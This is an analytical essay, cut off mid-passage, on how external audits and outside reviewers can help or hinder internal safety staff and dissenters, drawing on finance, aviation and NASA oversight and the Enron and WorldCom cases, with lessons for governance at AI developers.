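# External audits as a tool of internal compliance and safety staff: finance, aviation and NASA, and what they suggest for AI labs

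## Why would a company's own safety staff want outside scrutiny?

Large organisations employ internal safety staff to find and report risks or violations within the organisation. They include internal auditors, compliance officers, safety engineers and, at companies that build advanced AI, AI safety researchers. They often know more than anyone else about a particular risk, but they tend to report, directly or a few levels up, to managers whose pay and promotion depend on shipping the product, launching on time or meeting the quarter's earnings target. A dissenter is an employee who says that a decision, product or account is unsafe or false when managers want to go ahead. The managers usually make the final decision in these disputes.

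Managers are sometimes right when they disagree with safety staff, who can misjudge a risk, and somebody has to weigh that risk against cost and delay. But the managers who weigh it have a stake in the decision, and people outside the discussion may never learn that the risk was in dispute. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, call this a structural conflict of interest at AI developers, and they mention pressure on safety teams to narrow the scope of their work or sign off early to meet a release date.

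Outside reviewers appeal to safety staff because they may take a concern beyond a manager who does not want to hear it. However, a favourable review can also give that manager a reason to ignore the dissenter. An outside reviewer here means any auditor, inspector, regulator, board of inquiry or evaluator who does not work for the organisation under review.

### Whom the staff answer to

Internal auditors have the most formal protection of the group, and the best data. Their job is to tell the board whether a company's governance, risk management and controls work. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) traces the discipline to the 1930s and describes it as standard at listed companies, financial firms and public bodies. The profession's standards have defined independence as freedom from conditions that threaten an internal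 auditor's ability to work without bias. According to *Standards Update Mapping new to old*, a guide from the Institute of Internal Auditors, one way to secure this independence is for the head of internal audit to have two reporting lines.

The functional reporting line covers the audit plan and the evaluation and pay of the head of internal audit. The administrative line covers expenses, personnel matters and day-to-day oversight. The Internal Audit Foundation's *2026 North American Pulse of Internal Audit* (2026) surveyed about 370 heads of internal audit, most of them in the United States, on whom they reported to on each line. At listed companies outside the financial sector, 95% reported functionally to an audit committee, a board or a similar body, and 78% reported administratively to the chief financial officer.

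So at most of these companies, the executive in charge of the accounts also approves the expenses of the people who check them. In Accounting Today's *Internal audit and the CFO*, a columnist who had warned against this for more than ten years conceded that the warnings had "fallen on deaf ears". The columnist would prefer internal auditors to report administratively to the chief executive, though the chief executive also cares about the earnings target. It is hard to say how much harm the usual arrangement does, because the survey measures how common it is, and a finance chief may never abuse it. Still, 30% of respondents called their funding insufficient in 2025, up from 22% a year earlier.

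The audit committee at the end of the functional line is a group of board members who oversee the company's accounts, internal auditors and external auditor. Under the U.S. Code, the members of a listed American company's audit committee must be directors who have no affiliation with the company and take no consulting or other fees from it beyond their pay as directors. The committee must set up a way for employees to raise accounting concerns confidentially and anonymously. It can hire its own lawyers and advisers, and the company must pay whatever the committee decides is appropriate.

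This committee is the closest thing to an outside audience for an internal auditor whose finding the finance chief dislikes. But its members are the company's own directors, and they depend heavily on what other people bring to them. The complaint procedure also covers only accounting and auditing, so it doesn't help a safety engineer who is worried about a valve.

AI safety researchers in California have a partial equivalent. Section 1107.1 of the state's Labor Code, as reproduced on FindLaw, requires large AI developers to run an anonymous internal channel for reports of catastrophic danger. The company must update the person who made the report every month and share the reports every quarter with its officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses. The protected employees, as defined on FindLaw, are those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety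 incidents". Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, goes further, proposing that these companies have internal auditors who report to the board. He also warns that senior management can capture such a function.

### Four kinds of outside reviewer

An external audit is a structured examination by an outside reviewer, against stated criteria, that ends in a conclusion others can rely on. Brundage and colleagues distinguish two activities that an audit can combine. Verification confirms whether a specific claim is true, and evaluation measures or analyses the properties of a system or an organisation. An accounting firm's yearly audit and an inspection against a regulator's rules both fit the definition easily. An advisory panel's annual report fits less well, as does an accident investigation, which starts from an accident rather than a standard. Dissenters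 have dealt with all of these. The practical differences between them are who appoints the reviewers, what the reviewers have access to, who receives their findings, and whether they can halt something.

| Outside reviewer (US example) | Who appoints it | What it may see | Who reads the result | Can it stop anything? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hired auditor (a listed company's accounting firm) | The company's audit committee | The accounts and the records behind them | The audit committee; investors see the opinion | No, but it can withhold a clean opinion, resign and alert the markets regulator |
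| Regulator (Federal Aviation Administration, FAA) | The government | Aircraft, parts, design organisations and manufacturers, at any time | The regulator and the certificate holder | Yes, at once in an emergency |
| Standing advisory panel (NASA's safety panel) | The head of NASA | Studies and plans that reach it by referral | The head of NASA, Congress and the public | No |
| Accident board (National Transportation Safety Board, NTSB) | The President, with the Senate's consent | Wreckage, test records and testimony, after an accident | The public, regulators and industry | No, it recommends |

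An outside reviewer is independent to the extent that the managers under review don't control the reviewer's appointment, pay, access, conclusions or publication. A reviewer can be very independent in one of these areas and much less so in another.

The weakness of hired auditors is that the company they audit pays them. To address this, American law makes the company's audit committee, not its managers, responsible for appointing the auditors, paying them and settling their disagreements with management. The audit firm may not also do the client's bookkeeping or internal audit, and its lead partner has to step aside after five years.

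Auditors who find signs of an illegal act must also tell management and make sure that the audit committee knows, unless the act is clearly inconsequential. They must report to the full board if the act materially affects the accounts, nobody has taken timely and appropriate action, and the failure to act is likely to justify a non-standard audit report or the auditor's resignation. The company then has one business day to notify the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator. If the auditors receive no copy of that notice, they have one more business day to send the SEC their own report, even if they resign. An employee who tells the auditor about a fraud could therefore cause the SEC to learn of it within days of the board. But every step before the board is told depends on the auditor's judgement, and the auditor often wants to keep the client.

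Regulators have enforcement powers that the others lack. Under the aviation title of the U.S. Code, the head of the FAA may reinspect an aircraft or a manufacturer at any time, and may amend, suspend or revoke a certificate when safety and the public interest require it. The holder normally gets a chance to answer first, and an appeal puts the order on hold. In an emergency, the order takes effect immediately. The holder then has 48 hours to request a review of whether the emergency is real, and the reviewing board must answer within five days. These powers help a dissenter only if the concern reaches an official willing to use them.

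Congress set up the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel after the Apollo spacecraft fire of January 1967, according to NASA. The panel is less independent of NASA than its position suggests. Under the U.S. Code's *Chapter 311—Safety* (2010), NASA's Administrator, who heads the agency under review, appoints all of the panel's members. There can be up to nine, serving six-year terms, and as many as four may be NASA officers or employees. The panel's advantage is that it reports every year to Congress as well as to the Administrator, so the Administrator cannot simply set the report aside.

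Accident boards score best on appointment and publication. The Congressional Research Service's 2016 report *The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB)* describes a board of five members who serve five-year terms. No more than three may belong to the same political party, and the board must hold most of its accident deliberations in public. Its founding statutes, as summarised by PolicyRisk, let it issue subpoenas and take depositions. The NTSB describes its task as determining the probable causes of accidents and recommending ways to prevent a repeat.

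Nobody has to adopt those recommendations, although the Department of Transportation's agencies must reply within 90 days. The board had issued more than 14,300 by 2016, and about 82% of them led to improvements that it considered acceptable. That is a good record for a body without enforcement powers, although the board assesses its own results. The difficulty for the dissenter is that the investigators arrive after the crash.

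### Commissioning, feeding and citing

A commissioned review brings in an outsider to examine a question that safety staff have already raised. The staff can rarely sign the contract themselves, so they have to persuade a manager or a board committee to do it, and whoever signs usually has a large say in what the question is. An audit committee has unusual freedom because it can choose its own advisers at the company's expense. Brundage and colleagues report that AI developers mostly let outsiders see non-public information under bespoke contracts, and that the developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the resulting reviews.

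Feeding a review means giving information to an outsider who is already conducting one. Much of this is routine. Heads of internal audit surveyed by the Internal Audit Foundation set aside about 4% of their plans to support the external audit. After an aircraft accident, the NTSB asks the manufacturer and the airline to assign technical staff to the investigation. These staff help establish the facts and may submit their own analysis, but NTSB employees write the conclusions. The Congressional Research Service thought this arrangement was necessary but a little dangerous, because the companies often have expertise that nobody else has and might use it to steer the inquiry. Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to interview staff as well as read documents. An insider who answers an auditor's questions can't control how the auditor interprets the answers, and may be easy to identify from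 them.

Citing an outside audit comes later, sometimes by years, and takes the least courage from the insider. NASA's Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel released its 2025 report in February 2026. According to NASA's summary, the panel warned about the workforce, budgets, acquisition and technical authority (the separate chain of engineers and safety officers who must consent before a project sets or waives technical requirements). NASA's Administrator, Jared Isaacman, responded that "Independent assessments like this will make NASA better". In *Chairman Babin Commends Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel’s 2025 Annual Report*, Brian Babin, who chairs the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee, which oversees NASA, thanked the panel for its independent oversight. An engineer who thinks a project has too few people can now quote a report that the head of the agency has publicly welcomed, although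 that welcome doesn't commit anyone to hiring more people.

Whistleblowing to the press differs from all of these because a reporter has no right to see the company's records and no stated criteria for judging them, and the result goes to everyone at once. People do it anyway, partly because they fear using internal channels. The Chartered Institute of Internal Auditors' *Whistleblowing and corporate governance* cites staff at Serco, a contractor that ran an out-of-hours doctors' service in Cornwall, England, who took their concerns to the media in 2012. Serco had a whistleblowing policy and several internal channels, but the staff feared what would happen if they used them. According to the same report, nearly 60% of heads of internal audit act as a whistleblowing channel. The institute points out that an internal auditor who runs the channel cannot also assure the board that it works.

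California's statute protects AI safety staff who disclose a catastrophic danger to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague in a similar job with authority to investigate. The list does not include private auditors or evaluators, so under that section alone, a researcher who briefs a hired evaluator without permission has no more protection than one who calls a journalist.

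### How to tell whether the outsider helped

Managers and the staff who find problems have long clashed in corporate finance, aircraft manufacturing and human spaceflight at NASA. In all three, outside reviewers were already at work when some of the worst disputes broke out.

The same three questions apply to every case: did the dissenter's concern reach someone able to act, did the decision change, and what happened to the dissenter?

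Someone able to act is a person who could delay, change or cancel the decision. An advisory panel qualifies only if its advice reaches such a person. It is harder to judge whether outside scrutiny changed the decision, because managers might have changed their minds without it. Timing also matters, because postponing a launch does far more for the crew than a recommendation in an accident report.

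The test should include what happens to the dissenter because colleagues are watching. Retaliation means punishment for raising a concern, ranging from dismissal to a lower pay ranking or exclusion from meetings, which can be very hard to prove. A good result on one question does not guarantee a good result on the others. For example, an accountant can get a false figure corrected but lose a career over it, and an engineer whom everybody ignored may stay in the job until retirement.

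## How can an outside audit strengthen a dissenter, and how can it backfire?

An employee whom managers have overruled can leave, keep arguing, or stay and say nothing. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Hirschman called the first choice exit and the second voice. Exit is leaving an organisation that is getting worse, as a customer does by switching to a rival, and voice is complaining in the hope of changing it. He argued that loyalty makes people slower to leave, which gives voice more time to work.

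Hirschman worried that the people most likely to leave are those who would have complained loudest. In Nigeria, the shippers who cared most about good service switched from the state railway to trucks. Because the railway could fall back on public money, losing their business did little to make it improve. Something similar can happen with safety staff. A respected researcher probably has the best job offers, and if they resign, the project continues with one fewer person objecting to it.

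Dissenters who stay in their jobs can lose influence. Hirschman discussed the officials in Lyndon Johnson's administration who doubted the Vietnam War but kept their posts. Their colleagues came to tolerate their doubts but discounted them as predictable.

His framework needs some adjusting for safety staff. The complainers he describes are mostly customers, citizens or members, who seldom risk their livelihoods and usually complain directly to the people in charge. An employee has more to lose and often has to go through a manager. An external audit can change both what employees gain by speaking up and what they risk.

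### Why bad news gets stuck in the middle

Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1985; journal version 1986) models how information gets lost on its way up an organisation. The model has a principal at the top, an agent at the bottom who does the work, and a supervisor in between who can see how well the agent does it. In the main example, a worker makes parts, some of them faulty. The supervisor tests a sample and reports the number of faulty parts to the principal, who otherwise sees only that the parts have arrived.

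If the principal can monitor everything that passes between the supervisor and the worker, the problem is easy to solve. The principal pays the supervisor a fixed salary, so the supervisor gains nothing by lying, and pays the worker less when the report is bad. But suppose the worker can secretly do favours for the supervisor. A bad report costs the worker money, so both do better by hiding the faulty parts and sharing the gain. In this simple case the principal can't get any information, however much it pays, and might as well not hire a supervisor. Tirole noted that the result is less bleak when the principal can observe some other outcome that tracks quality.

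The favours are rarely cash, because a bribe leaves evidence. Workers can instead refrain from striking. Defence contractors give jobs to officials they have dealt with, and can say they hired them for their talent. Tirole also cited the sociologist Michel Crozier, who studied a Paris accounting agency and the French tobacco monopoly and found that foremen mostly sided with their workers and were poor sources of information about their own shops. This is decent evidence that such coalitions exist, but it doesn't show how much information is lost because of them, and Tirole described some of his evidence as casual.

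The hierarchy might have a board of directors at the top, a project manager in the middle and the project team at the bottom. The manager and most of the team will share the credit if the product ships on time. The dissenter is the team member who won't go along with them.

Most obviously, an audit can help a dissenter by carrying their concern past the manager who is blocking it. Tirole expected principals to want this kind of bypass, which he called leapfrogging the supervisor. His examples of people who could do it included independent auditors, consultants and civil servants who move from post to post. They don't stay long enough to build up many favours with the people they are checking, but they often see less than a permanent supervisor would. A dissenter can make up for some of that by telling the auditor which test result to ask for.

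But the auditor is also an intermediary. One of Tirole's examples of a three-tier structure is a bank, an auditor and a firm that is being taken over, and he cited earlier work suggesting that an auditor may side with the firm when estimating its costs. He asked "Who will take care of the caretakers?" and compared the difficulty to setting up a special police corps to check the police.

An auditor can also be useless without lying, by agreeing not to look. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) extends Tirole's model to cover a deal made in advance, in which the agent rewards the supervisor for not monitoring at all. The paper finds that the principal can ignore this danger when monitoring is inexpensive and likely to turn up information. A dissenter's tip therefore has a second use, because an auditor who knows where to look can no longer claim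 that looking would have cost too much.

Tirole's model has a bigger gap when applied to dissenters. In it, the person at the bottom benefits from hiding the truth, so the model explains why silence is normal but explains little about the employee who speaks up. It also mostly assumes that the principal wants to know the truth. Tirole allowed that the top two tiers can collude against the bottom one, and gave a conscript army as an example. A board that badly wants a good quarter may have the same incentives as the manager, in which case a concern that gets past the manager is still ignored.

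### What else the auditor can do for the dissenter

An engineer might think a valve sticks in cold weather and want three more weeks of tests, while the manager thinks the engineer worries too much. So far this is one person's judgement against another's, and the manager's counts for more.

An auditor can turn the engineer's opinion into evidence that others can check. The auditor asks for the test records, finds that nobody ran the valve below 5°C, and reports this with a reference to the file. A board member who knows nothing about valves can understand the gap in the records without having to decide whether the engineer is a worrier. An audit also helps Hirschman's licensed doubters, because the finding now comes from somebody who doesn't object to everything. It works less well for concerns based on experience or a hunch, which may be correct but give the auditor nothing to look up.

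The finding may also shift the burden of proof. Before the audit, the engineer had to show that the valve was dangerous. If the audit's criteria require a test at the lowest operating temperature, the manager now has to show that the valve is safe, or explain in writing why the project should go ahead without the test. This can decide the dispute, because three weeks before a deadline the evidence often doesn't settle the question, and whoever has the burden of proof loses. But the shift depends on the criteria, and an auditor who merely recommends more testing leaves the burden on the engineer. Always putting the burden on the manager also has a drawback, because some worried engineers are wrong and the tests cost money.

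An auditor can also make retaliation more visible and riskier for the manager. If the engineer's name is in the audit file in March and the engineer is dismissed in May, the auditor and the board can ask why. A manager who expects those questions may decide against the dismissal. The protection is weaker against retaliation that is subtler than dismissal, and it lasts only as long as the auditor keeps coming back. It also requires somebody outside the organization to know who raised the concern, which is awkward for an employee who would rather stay anonymous.

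The last benefit can come before any dispute begins, because managers find budget and time for work they expect an auditor to ask about. If the auditor always asks for cold-weather tests, the engineer can request them in the ordinary budget round and point to the coming audit, without accusing anyone. For safety staff who are short of money, this may help more than a dramatic intervention later. This benefit is also the one that most easily goes wrong, since an auditor may not ask about the problems most likely to kill someone.

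### How the same audit can hurt

A manager can use a clean report to silence the dissenter. If the manager says in a meeting that the auditors looked at the issue and found nothing, the dissenter will find it hard to respond, especially when few of the people present have read what the audit covered. How much a clean report should reassure people depends on how likely the audit was to find the problem if it existed.

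As an invented example, say there is a 30% chance that the valve is defective, and that the auditor never reports a defect that isn't there. If the audit would catch a real defect 80% of the time, a clean report should lower the estimate from 30% to about 8%. If the audit consisted mainly of reading procedures and would catch a real defect only 10% of the time, the estimate should fall only to about 28%. The two reports may have nearly identical wording. A manager who treats the weak report like the strong one will mostly stop worrying about the valve even though the risk has barely changed, and the engineer will be worse off than if there had been no audit.

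Staff may also prepare for the audit instead of the risk. Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, made this problem famous in *The Audit Society*, first a 1994 paper and then a 1997 book. He was writing mainly about Britain, where auditing had spread from company accounts to hospitals, schools and universities. Auditors can't easily judge a surgeon's or a teacher's work, so they check the organisation's own systems for checking it. The organisation then learns to produce systems that are easy to audit.

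Power thought an audit could go two ways. A few administrators might deal with the auditors while everybody else carries on as before, or people might start working to meet the audit's measures, which can do more damage because it changes the job. Outsiders feel reassured either way. When a scandal shows that the auditors missed something, the usual remedy is more auditing.

Tirole's model offers a reason why organisations drift in this direction. When managers can't trust the information coming up to them, they rely on impersonal rules, because it is fairly easy to check whether someone has followed a rule. Audit checklists are attractive for the same reason. This is a problem for the engineer, because an auditor can easily check that a valve test has a signature but not that it was a good test.

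Power's argument is stronger as a warning than as a general description. It doesn't establish how often audits are empty, or how to distinguish an empty one from a useful one in advance. Maltby rejected his central phrase in the title of her critique, *There is no such thing as audit society*, but acknowledged that his paper had enjoyed "an extraordinary degree of success" and that its terms had spread well beyond accounting. That popularity isn't evidence that he was right. Even a ritual audit held every March can help a dissenting engineer, because it provides a date by which the files must be in order and a person who is supposed to read them.

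An audit can do damage before it starts, because employees who expect outsiders to read their messages may stop writing down their doubts. A manager may ask people to "call me about this", or a lawyer may advise the team to keep speculation out of email. Some of this caution is reasonable, since people need room to think aloud and a careless message can look terrible later. But the auditor needs those written doubts as evidence to support an engineer's opinion, and a new engineer may need them when the same problem comes up two years later.

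Finally, managers may treat contact with the auditor as disloyalty. They can require all questions to go through one liaison officer, sit in on interviews, or remember who talked to the auditor longer than they had to. Colleagues may also see it as disloyal, because a delay costs them their bonuses too. Tirole's coalitions depend on members trusting each other to keep quiet, and briefing an outsider breaks that trust in a way that objecting privately to the manager does not. Hirschman saw loyalty as a reason for people to stay and speak, but if talking to the auditor counts as disloyal, loyal employees have a reason to say nothing.

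### When is it worth speaking up?

A very simple model puts these effects together. A dissenter speaks if

p × b > r × c

where p is the chance that the decision-makers heed the concern, b is how much the dissenter values that result, r is the chance of retaliation, and c is how much retaliation would cost the dissenter. The left side is the expected benefit of speaking and the right side is the expected cost.

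The numbers below are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. Here b is 100 and c is 60. A captured auditor is one who sides with the managers under review.

| Arrangement | p | r | Expected benefit (p × b) | Expected cost (r × c) | Does the dissenter speak? | Value of b needed to speak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No auditor | 0.1 | 0.3 | 10 | 18 | No | More than 180 |
| Auditor who reports to the board | 0.4 | 0.3 | 40 | 18 | Yes | More than 45 |
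| Captured auditor | 0.05 | 0.4 | 5 | 24 | No | More than 480 |

The auditor who reports to the board makes speaking up worthwhile because it now has a decent chance of achieving something. The chance of retaliation is still 0.3, but the dissenter is now willing to accept it.

Leverage is the added chance that a dissenter's concern changes a decision because an outside reviewer exists. Here it is 0.4, which is more than the 0.3 increase in p, because without an auditor this dissenter keeps quiet and the concern has no chance of changing the decision.

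A captured auditor doesn't change the same dissenter's decision, because they would have stayed silent without an auditor too. It does deter people with more serious concerns. Without an auditor, anyone who values being heeded at more than 180 will speak, but a captured auditor raises that threshold to 480. An engineer at 250, who would have spoken up and had a one-in-ten chance of stopping the project, now says nothing. The company may therefore hear only from the most alarmed people, and it can easily mistake the others' silence for good news.

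Even without an auditor, a dissenter with p at 0.1 would speak if the chance of retaliation fell below about 0.17. A good job offer might also be enough. If it halved the loss from retaliation to 30, the expected loss would be 9, against an expected benefit of 10. Hirschman similarly argued that the possibility of exit can strengthen voice, though he also thought that easy exit tempts people to leave without arguing first.

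Most of the benefits and harms fit in the formula. Getting past the manager, producing evidence and shifting the burden of proof all raise p, while a misleading clean report and missing records lower it. Making retaliation visible should lower r, and a suspicion of disloyalty raises it. Which row of the table a company ends up in probably depends heavily on who appoints and pays the auditor.

The formula leaves out the time staff spend preparing for the audit instead of working on the risk, a harm that occurs even if nobody has a concern to raise. It also treats p and r as independent, though in practice they are likely to be correlated. A dissenter who is publicly proved right may be hard to punish, or may be in more danger than before because they embarrassed a powerful manager.

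People also don't weigh a lost career the way the formula does. Someone with a mortgage and a work visa may refuse even a small chance of ruin, whatever the expected benefit. Others speak up because they think they must, or because they couldn't live with having said nothing if the valve failed, while the formula treats silence as having no downside. Employees don't know p or r, so they guess, mostly from what happened to the last person who complained, which they may have heard third-hand. Even a well-designed audit won't change those guesses unless people on the team have heard of it and believe in it.

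The model also leaves out whether the dissenter is right. In the table, an auditor who reports to the board lowers the threshold for speaking from 180 to 45, so the engineer with the valve speaks up, along with people whose complaints are minor or mistaken. If the auditor passes on every complaint, the board will start to skim them, and p will fall for everyone. To keep p at 0.4, the auditor must be able to tell good concerns from bad ones, which takes technical skill and enough time with the people who raised them.

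## What happened when finance staff took accounting problems to outsiders?

Enron, WorldCom and Wirecard each received clean audit opinions from one of the world's largest accounting firms in years when some of their own employees knew or suspected that the accounts were false. At each company, an employee eventually raised the problem and an outside firm looked into it. WorldCom's fraud became public within a month. Enron's review led to no action, and the lawyer who arranged Wirecard's first inquiry lost his job.

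### Enron, 2001

Enron, an energy trading company in Houston, used partnerships to hide more than $1 billion of debt, according to HeraldNet's *Enron witness backs Lay* (2002). One of the early objectors was Carl Bass, a partner at Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen. He worked in the firm's Professional Standards Group, which advised other Andersen auditors on difficult accounting. He was complaining about Enron's methods by 1999, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Auditor Complained About Enron in 1999*. In one dispute, Bass questioned a $50 million gain that Enron wanted to record on a deal with the video rental chain Blockbuster.

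Enron found Carl Bass "too rule-oriented", and in 1999 he lost his audit work on one of its subsidiaries. In March 2001 Enron complained again, calling him too "cynical" about its transactions, and Andersen took him off all Enron matters. Fox News' *Andersen Partner Duncan Pushed the Rules* reported that David Duncan, who ran the Enron audit, testified that he then appealed to Enron on Bass's behalf, but that Enron's chief accounting officer, Rick Causey, held firm. Fox News' *Andersen Whistleblower Was Removed* quoted an Andersen executive's handwritten note: "Client sees need to replace Carl."

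Bass did not report to anyone at Enron, but Enron still got rid of him. The appeal was odd because a senior auditor was asking a client for permission to consult his own colleague. Bass's concern did reach people at Andersen who could have refused to sign Enron's accounts, but Andersen signed them.

Five months later Sherron Watkins, an Enron vice president, wrote to the chief executive, Kenneth Lay, that the company might "implode" over its accounting. They met on 22 August 2001, about a week after Lay's predecessor, Jeffrey Skilling, abruptly resigned. Lay promised to look into it. Fox News' *Enron Whistleblower Testifies Before House Panel* reported Watkins's testimony that his only response was to ask Enron's own law firm to investigate.

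The firm, Vinson & Elkins, agreed not to second-guess Andersen's accounting advice, although Watkins was complaining about the accounting. In October it told Enron that its findings didn't justify a wider investigation. A review with that limit had almost no chance of catching an accounting fraud, so its conclusion was weak evidence that the accounts were sound. The firm was also close to the matters it was reviewing. By 30 October Watkins was urging Lay to admit publicly that he had received bad advice from both Andersen and Vinson & Elkins.

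By then the SEC had opened an informal inquiry, and Watkins had told Lay that "we need to come clean", according to PBS (2002). Lay promised her to fire both firms but changed his mind the next day, Fox News (2015) reported. Enron filed for bankruptcy in early December.

Watkins took her concern to Lay, the most powerful person in the company, but it changed nothing that mattered to investors. She told Congress that she believed Skilling and the finance chief, Andrew Fastow, had duped Lay. A jury convicted Lay of fraud in 2006, but he died before he could appeal, and a judge vacated the conviction. If the jury was right, Watkins had warned someone who had his own reasons to want a narrow review.

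Enron moved Watkins to another department. Nearly a decade after Enron's collapse, the Texas board that licenses accountants revoked Bass's licence after deciding he had violated professional standards in his audits, according to the Associated Press' *Accountants, Texas Board Still at Odds Over Enron*. CBS News quoted a former accounting professor who thought Bass deserved a medal.

### WorldCom, 2002

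WorldCom, a telephone company, changed auditors in the spring of 2002, so its internal audit team took accounting problems to two outside firms within about three months. The team got very different answers from them.

The best account of the WorldCom fraud comes from three directors who joined the board after it came out. In *Report of Investigation*, Beresford, Katzenbach and Rogers (2003) counted more than $9 billion of false or unsupported accounting entries between 1999 and 2002. Over $7 billion of this reduced reported line costs, which are the costs of carrying calls and data. At first WorldCom did this by drawing down reserves for future bills. When those ran out, it began booking line costs as if they were investments in equipment.

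If a company books a $100 million bill as an expense, for example, this year's profit falls by $100 million. If it books the bill as an asset that will last 20 years, this year's profit falls by only $5 million. WorldCom booked about $3.85 billion of expenses as assets in 2001 and early 2002. Its overall aim was to report line costs at about 42% of revenue, when they typically exceeded 50%.

Many accountants at WorldCom knew about the false entries. Some refused to make them, and one who went along was afraid of losing his job and his immigration status. Staff in the group that kept the records of WorldCom's property told investigators that they had nowhere to complain. Their bosses were requesting or making the entries, and they understood that internal audit reported to Scott Sullivan, the chief financial officer, who was behind the scheme.

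Telling Andersen did not help, and it got one employee reprimanded. In October 2000 a finance employee in Britain told Andersen's British auditors that headquarters had made his unit cut its line costs by $33.6 million without any support for the change. The auditors passed this to Andersen's American team, which appears to have asked WorldCom's senior managers about it and accepted their explanation. The controller, David Myers, then reprimanded the employee and told him never to do it again. When staff in Britain kept talking to the auditors in early 2002, Myers wrote, "Do not have anymore meetings."

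Cynthia Cooper, who ran internal audit, had a similar experience. Early in 2002 her team concluded that WorldCom's wireless business had set aside far too little for customers who wouldn't pay. She asked Ken Avery of Andersen about it before the March meeting of the audit committee and again afterwards. Both times he assured her that the reserves were adequate for the company as a whole. This was also Sullivan's standard answer, and Beresford and colleagues found no evidence that Andersen had tested it.

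On 26 March, Sullivan and two other managers telephoned Cooper after a discussion with Andersen. Sullivan was upset that she had approached the auditors without speaking to Myers first, and he shouted at her in another call a few days later. Cooper got no help from the outside auditor, and her question led to a row with Sullivan, to whom she partly reported.

Andersen was in a weak position to help. Myers refused its repeated requests to look at the computerised general ledger, the main record of the company's transactions. As far as the investigators could tell, Andersen never told the audit committee about the refusal, or that it had internally rated WorldCom a "maximum risk" client. Its 2001 report to the committee graded the company's controls on a scale of green, yellow and red, and every grade was green. Committee members took this as proof that the controls were excellent.

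Andersen's role as outside auditor had also narrowed the work of Cooper's internal audit team. Until early 2002, the team mostly examined operations and left the accounts to Andersen, partly to avoid duplicating work. Another reason, according to one employee, was that the team didn't want to be seen digging in Sullivan's "backyard". The team was also short of staff, with one auditor for every 3,111 employees, compared with one for every 1,639 at other telecoms companies.

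Because of these habits, they nearly missed the fraud. During an audit of capital spending in late 2001, the team received a chart that attributed $2.3 billion, about a third of the company's capital spending, to "Corporate". Glyn Smith, a manager on the team, asked what the money was for. The investigators never established what answer he got, but internal audit's final report cut the figure to $174 million and listed line costs in a footnote among the items left out. The fraud involved those line costs, but nobody followed up on the footnote for about six months.

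### What KPMG changed at WorldCom, and what it didn't

In late May 2002 Cooper's team brought forward a second audit of capital spending and widened it to cover the accounting. On 29 May an employee told them about entries called "prepaid capacity", which totalled about $800 million a quarter. Myers emailed Cooper to ask why she was bothering with capital spending. About a week later Sullivan asked her to wait until the third quarter, by which time he planned to "clean up" some items, but she continued the audit.

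Gene Morse, another manager on the team, got into the computerised journal system and quickly found the entries, which were for enormous, suspiciously round amounts. On 17 June Cooper and Smith walked from office to office asking for the paperwork behind the entries. Two people sent them to someone else, and the last person they asked, Myers, admitted he had no support for the entries and said he wasn't going to create any.

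Cooper had already told Farrell Malone and Max Bobbitt about the entries. Malone was the partner in charge at KPMG, which had just replaced Andersen, and Bobbitt chaired the audit committee. Both encouraged her to keep going but wanted more information before they took the matter to the full committee. Myers provided it on 18 June, when he repeated his admission to Malone. The next evening Malone told Sullivan that he disagreed with the accounting and that the committee had to hear about it.

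Sullivan then asked Bobbitt for a few more days to look for other costs that might justify the numbers. Bobbitt refused, and the committee met the same day, 20 June. Sullivan argued that the company was only matching its costs to the revenue they would bring in later. Some of the directors who weren't accountants found this reasonable, and some thought KPMG didn't understand the telecoms business. The committee gave him until Monday to put his case in writing.

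On Monday 24 June KPMG rejected the argument. Andersen's representatives agreed that the accounting broke the rules and withdrew their firm's opinion on the 2001 accounts. WorldCom fired Sullivan, obtained Myers's resignation and announced the misstatement on 25 June. It filed for bankruptcy in July, the month Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act.

It would be easy to conclude that a better auditor exposed the fraud, but a lot else changed that spring:

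- Bernard Ebbers, the chief executive whose growth promises had driven the fraud, resigned in April.
- The SEC had sent the company a letter of inquiry in March.
- Enron's collapse had made directors more nervous. WorldCom's audit committee usually met for about an hour, but its February meeting lasted nearly two.
- Cooper's team had started to audit the accounts as well as operations, and unlike Andersen it could get into the ledger.
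- Managers in the operations group had noticed that the spending figures didn't add up. One of them found the entries himself within about ten minutes of searching.
- Myers had stopped defending the entries.

Bobbitt had also been backing Cooper in her conflicts with Sullivan since early 2002, before KPMG was involved. Andersen reached the same conclusion as KPMG once it saw the entries, so it seems to have missed the problem because it failed to look, rather than because it read the rules differently.

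KPMG didn't find the fraud, but it probably helped in the week after Myers confessed. Cooper had evidence that the entries had no support, but Sullivan had a theory to justify them, a good reputation and an audience that partly believed him. Malone, as the directors' own auditor, could tell them that no theory would justify the entries. He was in a good position to say so because KPMG had never signed WorldCom's accounts, whereas Andersen would have had to contradict its own audit opinion. Cooper also had good reason not to bring Andersen a half-finished case, since Sullivan had objected the last time she asked it a question.

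Nobody can say whether the fraud would have continued for another quarter with Andersen as auditor. Sullivan already planned to hide the entries in a restructuring, and a few weeks' delay might have given him enough time to try. The record is also one-sided because the investigators could not interview Sullivan, Myers, Ebbers or anyone at Andersen.

On the three-part test, this is still the best result of the three companies. Cooper's concern reached a committee chair who could act, the directors reversed the accounting within days, and she kept her job despite the shouting. *Time* magazine named her and Watkins among its people of the year for 2002. But that result covers only the last few weeks. The employee in Britain had raised a valid concern with the outside auditor more than 18 months earlier and got a reprimand for it.

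A year after the announcement, KPMG (2003) sent the audit committee a list of material weaknesses, meaning flaws in financial controls that could let a significant error go uncaught. Andersen's earlier report had been all green, but KPMG had the advantage that everyone knew by then where to look for problems.

### Wirecard, 2018 to 2020

Wirecard was a German payments company with a large business in Asia. Pav Gill, its in-house lawyer in Singapore, heard from colleagues who suspected fraud in the regional accounts. In Masala's interview *Meet Pav Gill, the Chief Legal Officer at Zipmex*, he recalled that his supervisor in Munich told him to hire an outside law firm for an independent report. The firm was Rajah & Tann, one of Singapore's largest. Within a couple of weeks it found evidence of falsified invoices, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Pav Gill (Singapore)*.

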